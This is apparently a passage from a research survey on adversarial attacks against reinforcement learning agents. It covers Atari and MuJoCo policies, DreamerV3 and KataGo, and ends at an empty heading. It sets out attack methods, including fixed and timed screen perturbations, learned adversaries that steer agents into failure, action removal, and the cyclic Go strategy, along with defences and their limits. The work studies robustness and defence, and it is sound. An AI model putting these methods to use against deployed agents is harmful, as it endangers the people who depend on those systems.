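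Agents with a memory seem harder to disturb with one fixed change. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and acts on a running summary of past frames. They first applied Tekgul and Marchal's fixed perturbation at up to 24/255 (about 0.094) per pixel, nine times the size that had ruined the DQN policy. The Pong score fell only from 21 to 18, an impact of 0.07. The drop was small partly because the attack began 200 steps into each episode. In a simulated walking task, the same method cut the reward by 23%.

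Wang and colleagues then allowed the perturbation to vary within a small set of directions. They computed 600 perturbations on successive frames, each lowering the agent's own estimate of its future reward, and extracted the 32 directions that best summarised them, out of 12,288 possible dimensions. Combining only these 32 directions, they lowered the Pong score to 3, an impact of 0.43, and cut the walking reward by 26%. In the walking task, an attack that could change every pixel independently cut the reward by 13%, and one that used 32 random directions cut it by 7%. Random directions should have little effect, because 32 of them capture on average only 0.26% of a gradient's squared length. The more informative result is that directions gathered from one stretch of play kept working in others. This agent's sensitivity is therefore also concentrated, though in a few dozen directions rather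 than one. Each score and reward figure is an average over five episodes.

### Averaging the gradients over many states

A direction computed from one random state depends on which state comes up. In 2024 Korkmaz proposed a method that combines all the states an agent visits, here over ten episodes:

1. In each state s, note the preferred action a* and convert the Q-values into probabilities π. The cross-entropy J = −log π(s′, a*) is low when the policy strongly prefers a* on input s′. Its gradient g, taken at s′ = s, is the direction in which that preference weakens fastest.
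2. Multiply g by itself to form the outer product g gᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th entries of g. Averaging these matrices over all the states gives the matrix L.
3. Find the eigenvector G of L with the largest eigenvalue. For any direction z of length 1, zᵀLz is the average of (z · g)² over the states, so G is the direction that overlaps most with the gradients as a whole. It has one entry per pixel, so one can view it as an image. In Pong it highlights the strip where the paddle moves.
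4. Collect a second set of states, compute its own leading direction G′, and test how well G′ fits the gradients of the first set.

The result of the last step is the feature correlation quotient,

Λ = (G′ᵀ L G′) / (Gᵀ L G)

which is 1 if G′ fits the first set as well as G does, and 0 if G′ is perpendicular to every gradient in it.

For example, if a network with two inputs has gradients (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1) at three states, then L is diagonal with entries 8/3 and 1/3, and G is (1, 0). A second set whose leading direction is (0, 1) would score 1/8, and one whose leading direction is halfway between the two axes would score 0.56.

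Korkmaz compared an undisturbed set of states with a second undisturbed set, with sets collected under four kinds of adversarial perturbation, and with sets collected under natural changes to the picture. The quotients, for policies with standard training, were:

| Second set of states | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
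| Nesterov momentum | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| DeepFool | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Elastic-net | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Compression artifacts | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Perspective | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Blur | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, two undisturbed runs have almost the same leading direction, which is good evidence that the sensitivity is systematic there. In Pong, the quotient between two undisturbed runs is only 0.49, so the leading direction seems to vary a good deal even without a disturbance. A low quotient in Pong therefore means little unless it is compared with 0.49. Compression artifacts also give 0.49, and the quotient for the perspective change is close enough that the difference could be chance.

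Korkmaz attributes the further falls to changes in the non-robust features that the disturbances bring out, but some of the fall probably has simpler causes. A disturbed policy plays differently and so receives different screens as input. Rotating the picture also moves the paddle and ball to other pixels, and the gradients would move with them even if the network kept using the same cues.

Squaring in step 3 discards the sign of each gradient. In the small example, (2, 0) and (−2, 0) count as full agreement, although a step that weakens the preferred action in one of those states strengthens it in the other. Adding G to every state therefore does not necessarily lower the return, even when the quotient is high. A few states with very large gradients can also determine G almost by themselves.

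### Other explanations for shared directions

Non-robust features would explain most of these findings, but so would a network that behaves almost linearly, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued the popular designs do. Korkmaz infers non-robust features from two findings, that one direction works in every state and that it moves decisions towards one action. Both are also true of the linear policy described above, and the proof holds even if w(b) is not a helpful pattern. For example, if a patch of the screen is black in every training frame, the weights on that patch in a linear network are always multiplied by zero and don't affect the error. Training therefore never corrects them, and they keep their random starting values. Brightening the patch would then shift the scores in the same way in every state, although the patch never helped the policy choose an action.

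Evidence from image classifiers suggests that leftovers of this kind do not explain all of the sensitivity. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped coarse structure and fine detail in the training images, the directions with small margins largely moved too. They would not have moved if the network's design alone had fixed them. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the fine detail removed also became far less sensitive to fine detail. Korkmaz's experiments did not alter the game screens in this way before training.

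In the cross-game results, a direction computed for one game can disturb a policy trained on another. Korkmaz interprets this as evidence that the games share visual patterns, but the policies also share a network design, and their screens come from the same console and software. Korkmaz showed that directions also transfer between four variants of Double DQN in Pong, with impacts of 0.97 or more, but these variants are closely related. Tekgul and Marchal varied the training algorithm but kept the same network design throughout. Computing directions from an untrained network of the same design, or from a very different network, would help distinguish these explanations. The most direct test would follow the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues by training a new policy on perturbed screens paired with the actions that the perturbations induce, then checking whether it can play the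 ordinary game.

The first premise does not depend on the answer to this question, because the scores fall whatever the cause. However, the evidence comes mostly from a few games, with about ten episodes per figure, and Korkmaz's own results cover only value-based agents. Korkmaz also reports sensitive directions in robustly trained policies.

The cause of the sensitivity matters more for policies that do not take pixels as input. Near-linearity does little harm when a policy has only a few inputs, but non-robust features could occur in any data. For example, the last decimal of a reading might reveal that it came from a machine in intensive care. A network could learn to rely on that decimal, and a rounding error would then be enough to change the recommended treatment.

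## When a changed action does harm

The second premise is that crossing a decision boundary does harm because the new action is materially worse than the old one. In the invented Pong example, this was true of copy B but hardly of copy A. An episode contains hundreds or thousands of decisions, and a perturbation may change many of them, so to judge the premise, we need a way to add up the harm from all the changed decisions.

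### Adding up the cost

Let Q*(s, a) be the true value of action a in state s, and let V*(s) be the value of the best action there. An agent that takes action a gives up V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is zero if a is the best action. For an episode that starts in state s₀, the expected loss compared with optimal play is

V*(s₀) − V(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ (V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

where V(s₀) is the expected return of the disturbed policy, and the states sₜ and actions aₜ are those that occur while the disturbed policy is running. Researchers call this the performance difference lemma, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002).

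*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the proof for the discounted case. On average, Q*(sₜ, aₜ) equals the reward rₜ plus γV*(sₜ₊₁), so each term of the sum is γᵗV*(sₜ) − γᵗrₜ − γᵗ⁺¹V*(sₜ₊₁). When the terms are added, the last part of each cancels the first part of the next. That leaves V*(s₀) minus the discounted rewards the agent collected, which is the loss.

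Suppose an episode passes through 100 states, each exactly once whatever the agent does, with two actions in each state and no discount. The action gap is 0.01 in 95 of the states and 10 in the other five. Switching all 95 harmless decisions lowers the return by 0.95, while switching only the five critical ones lowers it by 50. Switching ten decisions chosen at random lowers the return by about 5.1 on average, but in 58% of draws all ten decisions are harmless and the loss is 0.10, and in every other draw the loss is more than 10.

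The rate of switched actions is a poor measure of danger. A perturbation that changes 5% of a policy's actions could cause almost any amount of loss, depending on which actions change.

With more than two actions, the action gap is only the smallest loss that a switch can cause. On the original Pong screen, the gap is 0.02, but a perturbation that makes the agent move down causes a loss of 0.47.

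A trained policy is also rarely optimal. The formula still holds if changed actions are compared with the policy's own undisturbed behaviour instead of optimal play, but some terms can then be negative, because a switch may replace a bad action with a better one. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) report such a case in *RoAd-RL*, using LunarLander, a simulated landing task. Their PPO agent had learned the task badly, with a best average score of 122.5 against 273.4 for a DQN agent. Three kinds of adversarial perturbation raised its return by 28% to 47%, averaged over the perturbation sizes tested. They warn against reading this as robustness, since the agent had little skill to lose.

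### Critical states as a basis for trust

In many tasks most decisions resemble the 95 harmless ones. A car on an empty highway can speed up a little or drift slightly to one side without consequence, but it has to brake when the vehicle in front brakes hard. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well:

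max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

The maximum and the mean are both taken over the available actions, and someone has to choose the threshold t. On the original Pong screen the mean value is 0.46, which is 0.16 below the maximum. That difference is eight times the action gap. The screen could count as critical even though the two best actions are nearly equal, because the third is bad.

Huang and colleagues argue that a person deciding whether to rely on a robot needs to know only what it would do in its critical states. They tested this on 60 online participants with two policies for simulated highway driving. The policies crashed about equally often, once per 700 steps and once per 640, but the second had trained for less than a third as long and failed in some simple traffic situations. The researchers took the most critical tenth of 10,000 steps of driving by each policy, grouped similar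 states into ten clusters and showed participants the most critical state in each. Participants who saw these states chose to take control from the second policy significantly more often than from the first. Participants who watched a minute of driving, or saw randomly chosen states, did not.

The method's weakness is that it uses the network's own Q-values, whereas the loss formula uses the true values. If a network has not learned that a red light matters, it may assign nearly equal values to braking and driving on, and the red light will then be missing from its list of critical states. Huang and colleagues discuss this case and rely on the user to notice the omission. Their other study, with 72 participants and hand-picked Pong screens, suggests that users may not notice it. Showing participants a wrong action in a critical state sharply lowered their trust, but leaving out a critical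 state had no significant effect on their reported trust. Participants may have given the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple.

With a good simulator, a tester can check how much harm a changed action does without relying on the network's estimates. The tester saves a state, forces each action in turn, lets the policy continue from there and compares the returns. This takes a lot of computation and covers only the saved states.

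### Attacks timed for critical moments

An attacker can use the same estimates to decide when to interfere. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that perturbed the screen only when the gap in probability between the policy's most and least likely actions exceeded a threshold. Each perturbation changed pixels by less than 0.007 and aimed to produce the action to which the policy gave the lowest probability. Across five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking every step. In the paper's Pong example, a perturbation while the ball is far away doesn't affect the score, but one as the ball arrives makes the paddle move down instead of up and miss.

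In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) defeated a DQN policy in the game Breakout with even less interference, perturbing about 1% of the frames. Their attacker could see only the policy's inputs and action probabilities, and used the spread of those probabilities to choose which frames to perturb.

Both results show how few changed actions can ruin an episode. They are also indirect evidence for critical states, because these attacks would work less well if the policies' outputs were a poor guide to which moments matter. They provide no evidence about critical moments that the outputs don't indicate, since an attack guided by those outputs would miss them.

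Lin and colleagues also tried to steer an agent to a state an attacker chose. They trained a separate network to predict future screens from a sequence of actions, and searched for a sequence that would end near the target. They then computed a perturbation that made the agent take its first action, and planned again from wherever the agent ended up. This worked more than 70% of the time in three of the five games, with targets up to 40 steps away. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were poorer. The targets were states that random play had reached, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could steer an agent into a disaster.

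### Adversaries that learn to plan

Timing an attack by a preference threshold is a rule of thumb. A more systematic approach uses the state-adversarial decision process, which *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced. It adds two things to the usual setting of states, actions and rewards:

- a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is s, for instance everything within a distance ε of s;
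- an adversary ν, which picks one observation ν(s) from that set.

The agent chooses its action based on the perturbed observation ν(s), but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. For example, a false GPS reading doesn't change where a car is, but it may cause the car to steer as if it were somewhere else.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a practical attack. If the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which it chooses what the agent observes and receives the negative of the agent's reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train it. Because the adversary maximises its long-run total reward, it can learn perturbations that have no immediate effect on the agent's reward but greatly reduce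 it 50 steps later. Training the adversary requires running the policy many times, but not access to the policy's weights or gradients.

They trained such adversaries against policies for simulated walking and running machines, which are rewarded for moving forward. In the Ant task, where the machine has four legs, the strongest earlier attack cut the return from 5687 to 268, and the machine more or less stopped. The learned adversary cut the return to −872 by making the machine travel backwards.

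Zhang and colleagues also tested a policy that didn't use a neural network. They computed an optimal policy for a small grid with a goal and some traps, and stored the values in a table, so there was no approximation error. An adversary that could misreport the agent's position by one cell still repeatedly drove it into a trap. A policy that used its past observations and actions, with only eight internal memory states, almost eliminated the damage. Some of the harm from perturbations therefore comes from acting on one unreliable observation at a time, and would remain even if the network were perfectly smooth. The grid is an extreme case, however, because an error of one cell can change which action is correct, unlike an invisible change to a screen.

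Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, tested policies trained with standard PPO against six kinds of disturbance. The table gives average returns. The limit, ε, is the maximum size of every disturbance in that row. The fifth column shows returns under an attack designed to change the policy's action as much as possible at each step, regardless of the consequences.

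| Task | Limit | Undisturbed | Random noise | Largest change in action | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3081 | 2923 | 1763 | 79 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4662 | 4628 | 4507 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5048 | 4463 | 918 | −213 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5381 | 5329 | 1768 | −3107 |

In the Ant task, random noise cost the policy 1% of its return, and the strongest attack of the same size took the return from 5381 to −3107. Returns varied a good deal from episode to episode, with standard deviations above 1000 in both conditions, but the difference of almost 8500 is far larger than that. The other three policies lost between 1% and 12% to noise and over 90% to the strongest attack. That attack was a learned adversary in all four tasks. For Hopper and HalfCheetah it was the one from Zhang and colleagues. For Walker2d and Ant it was a later design in which a trained program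 picks the direction of the attack at each step and the one-step gradient formula then computes the perturbation. (Training against attacks reduced these losses but also lowered the undisturbed returns.)

In the Walker2d row, changing the action as much as possible at every step left the policy with 97% of its return, while an attack that planned for low return left it with 7%. These actions are continuous forces, but the lesson from the 100 states still applies. The number and size of the changes don't show how much harm they do.

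Hopper, a one-legged machine, observes only 11 numbers. If its action responds linearly, the worst perturbation of those numbers at one step moves the action at most about six times as far as uniform noise of the same limit typically does. Over many steps, random pushes largely cancel, but an adversary can keep pushing in the same direction. If the effects simply added up over 100 steps, the adversary's advantage would grow by a further factor of √100, or 10. A noise test on a policy with few inputs is therefore more informative about a single decision than about a long sequence of them.

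For these four policies, the second premise is true of the worst case and nearly false of random noise. An attack shows that at least a certain amount of harm is possible, so the true worst case could be worse. Recent attacks have improved only modestly, though. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) built an attack that fits each perturbation to the ones before it, and they report that it outperforms earlier planned attacks by about 3%.

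### When a policy can recover

A common reply is that a policy observes the result of each action and can correct it. If a car steers slightly too far left for a tenth of a second, its sensors will show that it is left of the lane's centre, and the policy will steer it back.

In the loss formula, V* and Q* are calculated assuming optimal play from the next step on, so a reversible mistake adds only a small loss. If each wrong action adds at most u, and a perturbation changes a fraction p of the H actions in an episode, the total loss is at most p·H·u. For example, with 1000 steps, 1% of the actions changed and u = 0.1, the total loss is at most 1.

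If a single mistake can end the episode, u can be as large as H, because a fall at the start loses a reward of up to 1 for every step. The bound then becomes p·H², which for the same numbers is more than the whole return. The same quadratic growth occurs in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no such program can avoid it without further assumptions about the task.

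It is also optimistic to assume that a policy acts well after a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) stress in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy's later observations depend on its earlier actions, so a mistake can lead to situations unlike those in training. A car trained only on driving in the centre of the lane may drive poorly near the edge. In that case the first error does little harm by itself, but more errors follow, and each adds a term to the sum.

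Recovery also depends on accurate observations after the mistake. When Kos and Song perturbed only every tenth frame of Pong, the policy had nine clean frames in which to correct the paddle, and the attack had little effect. When they left each perturbation in place over those nine frames, the attack was as effective as computing a new perturbation for every frame. A brief sensor glitch resembles the isolated perturbations, while a dirty lens or a miscalibrated instrument resembles the sustained ones.

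A policy can recover from isolated errors in a task that leaves room to correct them, provided that it acts well in the states those errors lead to and can observe its state accurately. Recovery can't be relied on against a planned attack, which can avoid the moments when an error is correctable. A timed attack also prevents recovery if it causes an error that can't be undone, such as letting the ball pass the paddle.

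The harm from a changed action varies greatly between tasks. Mohan and colleagues ran the same three attacks on landing and on simulated highway driving. On LunarLander, the worst attack cut a SAC agent's return to 59% of its undisturbed level, averaged over perturbation sizes up to 0.05. The highway agents kept at least 97% of theirs. Highway driving may tolerate changed actions better, but two features of the test weaken that conclusion. First, all three attacks compute each perturbation separately, and the Walker2d policy also looked safe until someone tried an attack that plans ahead. Second, a policy that ignored its observations would produce the same figures as one of the highway agents, which scored exactly 1.000 times its undisturbed return under every attack and with every protective filter, including filters that badly hurt another highway agent's performance.

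### Measuring the strength of an attack

Nearly all of these studies fix one perturbation size for the whole episode. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the same size can be trivial in one state and overwhelming in another. Their example is a grid with a narrow bridge. In open ground, where many neighbouring cells lead to similar futures, the agent will still recover if an attacker hides almost everything from it. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing virtually impossible, even for an agent with unlimited training against it. A sensible policy loses little by avoiding the bridge if there is another route, but otherwise the attack makes the task unsolvable.

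They therefore define strength by the return that remains achievable. An attack preserves a fraction α of the reward if, for every state and action, a policy adapted to the attack can still reach

Q_worst + α (Q_clean − Q_worst)

where Q_clean is the best achievable value with no attack and Q_worst is the best achievable value under the most severe attack allowed. If these are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave at least 68 within reach. The permitted perturbation is then large in open ground and small on the bridge.

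A low score under attack can be due to the policy or to information destroyed by the perturbation. If a well-adapted policy could still have scored 68 and the tested policy scored 10, at least 58 points of the loss are due to the policy. If no policy could have scored above 10, the perturbation destroyed information that the task requires, and the loss is not evidence of a misplaced boundary. The returns that Li and colleagues measured do not separate these two causes.

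In practice nobody knows the best achievable values, so Schott and colleagues estimate them with a neural network that takes the perturbation size as an input. In tests on HalfCheetah against a fixed policy, lower settings of α produced larger perturbations and lower returns, as intended. But the method has the same weakness as critical states. If the network has not learned that a state is dangerous, the method will permit a large perturbation there and classify the attack as mild.

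## Where the disturbing inputs would come from

The third premise is that inputs which cross harmful boundaries occur in use. Most of the experiments so far assumed an attacker who can rewrite what the policy observes. An opponent can also make a policy fail with ordinary moves, and the scene can change by chance, as when the lighting shifts or someone leaves an object on a counter. An attacker searches for the worst input, whereas a chance change is unlikely to be the worst one, so each source needs its own evidence.

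### Attackers with access to the input

In the 2023 paper on redefining robustness, Korkmaz writes that researchers studying computed attacks usually assume the attacker has access to the policy's perception system and knows its training algorithm, network design and training data. They also assume the attacker can alter observations in real time, using perturbations that take a lot of computation.

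Other researchers have relaxed most of these assumptions. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on a substitute policy, Zhang and colleagues did not use the weights or gradients, and Tekgul and Marchal avoided the computing delay by preparing one perturbation in advance. All of these attacks still need a way to change the network's inputs while it is running.

An attacker with enough access to alter a policy's inputs directly often has easier options. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to an attack that inserted two extra moves into a Go program's position, since an attacker who can force moves on the program could make it resign. Likewise, an intruder in a car's computer could replace the whole camera image or send a false steering command. Invisible perturbations add to the danger mainly when a larger change would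 be noticed, for instance by a person watching the same screen or by software that rejects implausible readings. They may also matter when the attacker controls only one of several data feeds.

An attacker can also block some of the policy's actions without changing its observations. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that agents trained by playing against themselves in poker and other games do badly when an adversary removes well-chosen actions. In a family of simplified poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. More training did not help the agents recover. Stable decision boundaries would not defend against this attack, because it doesn't alter the input.

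### Opponents who only make legal moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, so an opponent can affect a Go program's input only through its moves. Wang and colleagues tested whether such an opponent could still exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Earlier attacks of this kind had beaten simulated robots with less than human skill, so it was possible that a much stronger policy would resist.

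KataGo combines a neural network with search. The network gives a probability for each move and estimates the chance of winning, and the search uses these to explore possible continuations. The amount of search per move is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary network in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the adversary started from random weights, it would have lost every early game against the full program. They therefore first trained it against older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

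The first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go, which led to the end of the game. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

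They then trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This cyclic adversary loses to amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. It also won 72% of 50 games against KataGo with ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

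Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but a person can learn to use its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

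A match in July 2026 gives an idea of the size of that effect. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Some analysts had thought a human might need six. In the deciding game Shin concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting, and the newspaper does not mention a cyclic trap. The two results are not directly comparable, because the versions of KataGo and the playing conditions differed. Still, Shin needed two extra stones and was not confident of winning again, while a researcher who knew the trap could give KataGo nine and still win.

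### What happened when developers defended the program

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated KataGo, and it won again with a slightly different form of the attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. One was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues. The figure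 for the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's summary of the follow-up work.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Games won by a cyclic adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
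| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the defences cannot be ranked from the table. It does show that extra search helps but does not remove the problem, and that every defended program lost a substantial share of games to a new adversary. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but worked less well against deeper search.

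Over the nine rounds of training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. The final defender beat every adversary except the last. To a human player, the new variants of the attack are barely different from the earlier ones and no harder to defend against.

The vision transformer's losses are evidence against the theory that convolutional networks are to blame. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result for a network that mixes the two designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the mixed network cut the attack's probability of success from 70% to 24%. But those games were fixed in advance, and Tseng and colleagues found fixed attacks easy to defend against. A new adversary trained against the mixed network would be a much harder test.

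*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the attack, contrasts two possibilities. KataGo may have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that extra training could fix, or it may have a vast number of errors, so that there is always another one to exploit. Later results fit neither perfectly. Most successful attacks belong to one family, but training on some members of that family has not protected KataGo from the rest.

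The KataGo project released its first official version with transformer support in July 2026. It described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and soon moved its main training run to them. Its update log lists no test against cyclic attacks. The earlier vision transformer's 78% loss rate may not carry over to these networks, which are stronger players, but it is a reason not to assume that the new design has solved the problem.

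### Why strong average play does not protect the worst case

A win rate is an average over the games that happen to be played. If a program wins 99% of ordinary games but loses whenever a certain pattern appears, and the pattern appears in one game in 10,000, its overall win rate is 0.99 × 0.9999, or about 98.99%. A tester would need about a million games before this drop of about 0.01 percentage points was as large as one standard error. But an opponent who can produce the pattern in every game would reduce the win rate to zero.

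Exploitability measures a policy's worst-case performance. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is how much better the best possible opponent does against the policy than against perfect play. Nobody can compute it for Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions, but a trained adversary gives a lower bound, because the best possible opponent does at least as well.

Self-play training can leave mistakes uncorrected when both players share them, even though it rewards each player for exploiting the other's mistakes and idealised versions converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, both players are the same network. If it misjudges rings of stones, neither side is likely to attack one, so the games rarely penalise the mistake. Having found the weakness in two network designs, Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause.

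They chose Go partly because robustness should be easy to achieve there. The programs are far better than people, the opponent has few options at each turn, and the game is adversarial throughout. Wang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Testing other policies this way may become easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which a policy for several interacting agents fails. MADRID does not train an opponent or compute gradients.

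The Go results support the third premise for policies that face a determined opponent, as some do in financial markets, where a rival can place orders. They are not evidence of small margins, because the adversary plays dozens of moves to reach an unusual position instead of slightly changing an ordinary one to cross a nearby boundary. KataGo receives an accurate input and still evaluates the position wrongly, so a certificate covering tiny changes to the input would not have prevented these losses.

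### Natural changes to the picture

Most policies face no attacker, so for them the premise depends on unintended changes to their inputs. Korkmaz compared six such changes with a computed attack, the Carlini–Wagner method, on policies with standard training in five Atari games. The changes were altered brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, a sideways or vertical shift, compression artifacts, and altered perspective. None of them uses information about the policy.

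The comparison needs a measure of how different two pictures look, which neither the max norm nor the Euclidean norm provides. Korkmaz used a perceptual distance called LPIPS, which compares the responses of a network trained to recognise images:

d(s, s′) = Σₗ (average over positions of ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗ(s) − yₗ(s′))‖²)

Here yₗ(s) stands for the network's responses to picture s at layer l, rescaled to a common size. The fixed weights wₗ determine how much each type of response counts, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The formula averages the squared differences over the positions in the picture, then adds up the averages over several layers. Identical pictures have a distance of 0, and a larger distance should mean a more visible difference.

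The table gives the impact of each change, with its perceptual distance in brackets.

| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed attack | 0.982 (0.066) | 0.451 (0.262) | 0.995 (0.613) | 0.928 (0.271) | 0.567 (0.134) |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 (0.031) | 0.913 (0.011) | 1.000 (0.219) | 0.951 (0.215) | 0.663 (0.105) |
| Blur | 0.979 (0.167) | 0.635 (0.071) | 1.000 (0.035) | 0.946 (0.144) | 0.589 (0.201) |
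| Rotation | 0.997 (0.052) | 0.635 (0.028) | 0.990 (0.102) | 0.942 (0.042) | 0.581 (0.102) |
| Shift | 0.985 (0.049) | 0.865 (0.065) | 1.000 (0.246) | 0.935 (0.095) | 0.623 (0.117) |
| Compression artifacts | 0.980 (0.024) | 0.884 (0.133) | 0.962 (0.251) | 0.803 (0.225) | 0.578 (0.159) |
| Perspective | 0.998 (0.040) | 0.865 (0.012) | 0.996 (0.014) | 0.968 (0.042) | 0.624 (0.044) |

The difference is largest in JamesBond, where changing the brightness and contrast had an impact of 0.913 at a distance of 0.011, while the computed attack had an impact of 0.451 at a distance of 0.262. The policy averaged 45 points under the first and 285 under the second, with standard errors of about 7 and 25, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In BankHeist, rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees removed 0.997 of the policy's achievable score, but the computed attack removed 0.982, which left little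 room for a larger effect.

In 22 of the 30 comparisons, the natural change did more damage than the computed attack, and at a smaller perceptual distance, but outside JamesBond the extra damage was never more than 0.1. The computed attack is also a weak baseline, because it minimises neither the perceptual distance nor the return. An attack designed to minimise them might do more damage at the same distance. The finding that matters for the third premise is that these policies collapsed under changes that nobody had computed against them.

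Some of the changes are larger than they sound. On the 84 by 84 screen that a DQN receives, a shift of one pixel is 1.2% of the width, the same as 48 pixels in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide. Turning the screen by 1.4 degrees moves a point at the middle of an edge by about one pixel. In Pong, where the ball is a few pixels across, Korkmaz shifted the picture by two pixels along one axis and one along the other.

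The brightness changes vary even more. Korkmaz multiplied each pixel by α and added β, choosing both separately for each game. In JamesBond, α was 0.9 and β was 20, which on a scale from 0 to 255 turns black into a very dark grey and leaves a pixel at 200 unchanged. In Riverraid, α was 2.4 and β was −275, which would turn everything darker than about 115 black. That could erase objects the player needs to see, and the lost score would then not be evidence of a misplaced boundary. A small shift or rotation moves the player and the obstacles together and hides very little, so most of that loss is the policy's own failure.

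A more basic objection is that the policies had never seen a rotated or brightened screen. The Atari software draws each game in exactly the same place and colours every time, so training gave the network no reason to tolerate anything else. Training on varied pictures might remove much of the effect, and Korkmaz did not include a policy trained that way. (Policies trained to resist computed attacks also failed under most of these changes.)

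The experiment also doesn't show how often such changes occur. Each one lasted for the whole episode, like a camera knocked out of position, so the policy never got a clean frame to recover from. Such changes are more plausible on robots, where cameras move and lighting varies, than in an Atari emulator, but someone has to measure how often they occur where the policy will be used.

### Objects left on the counter

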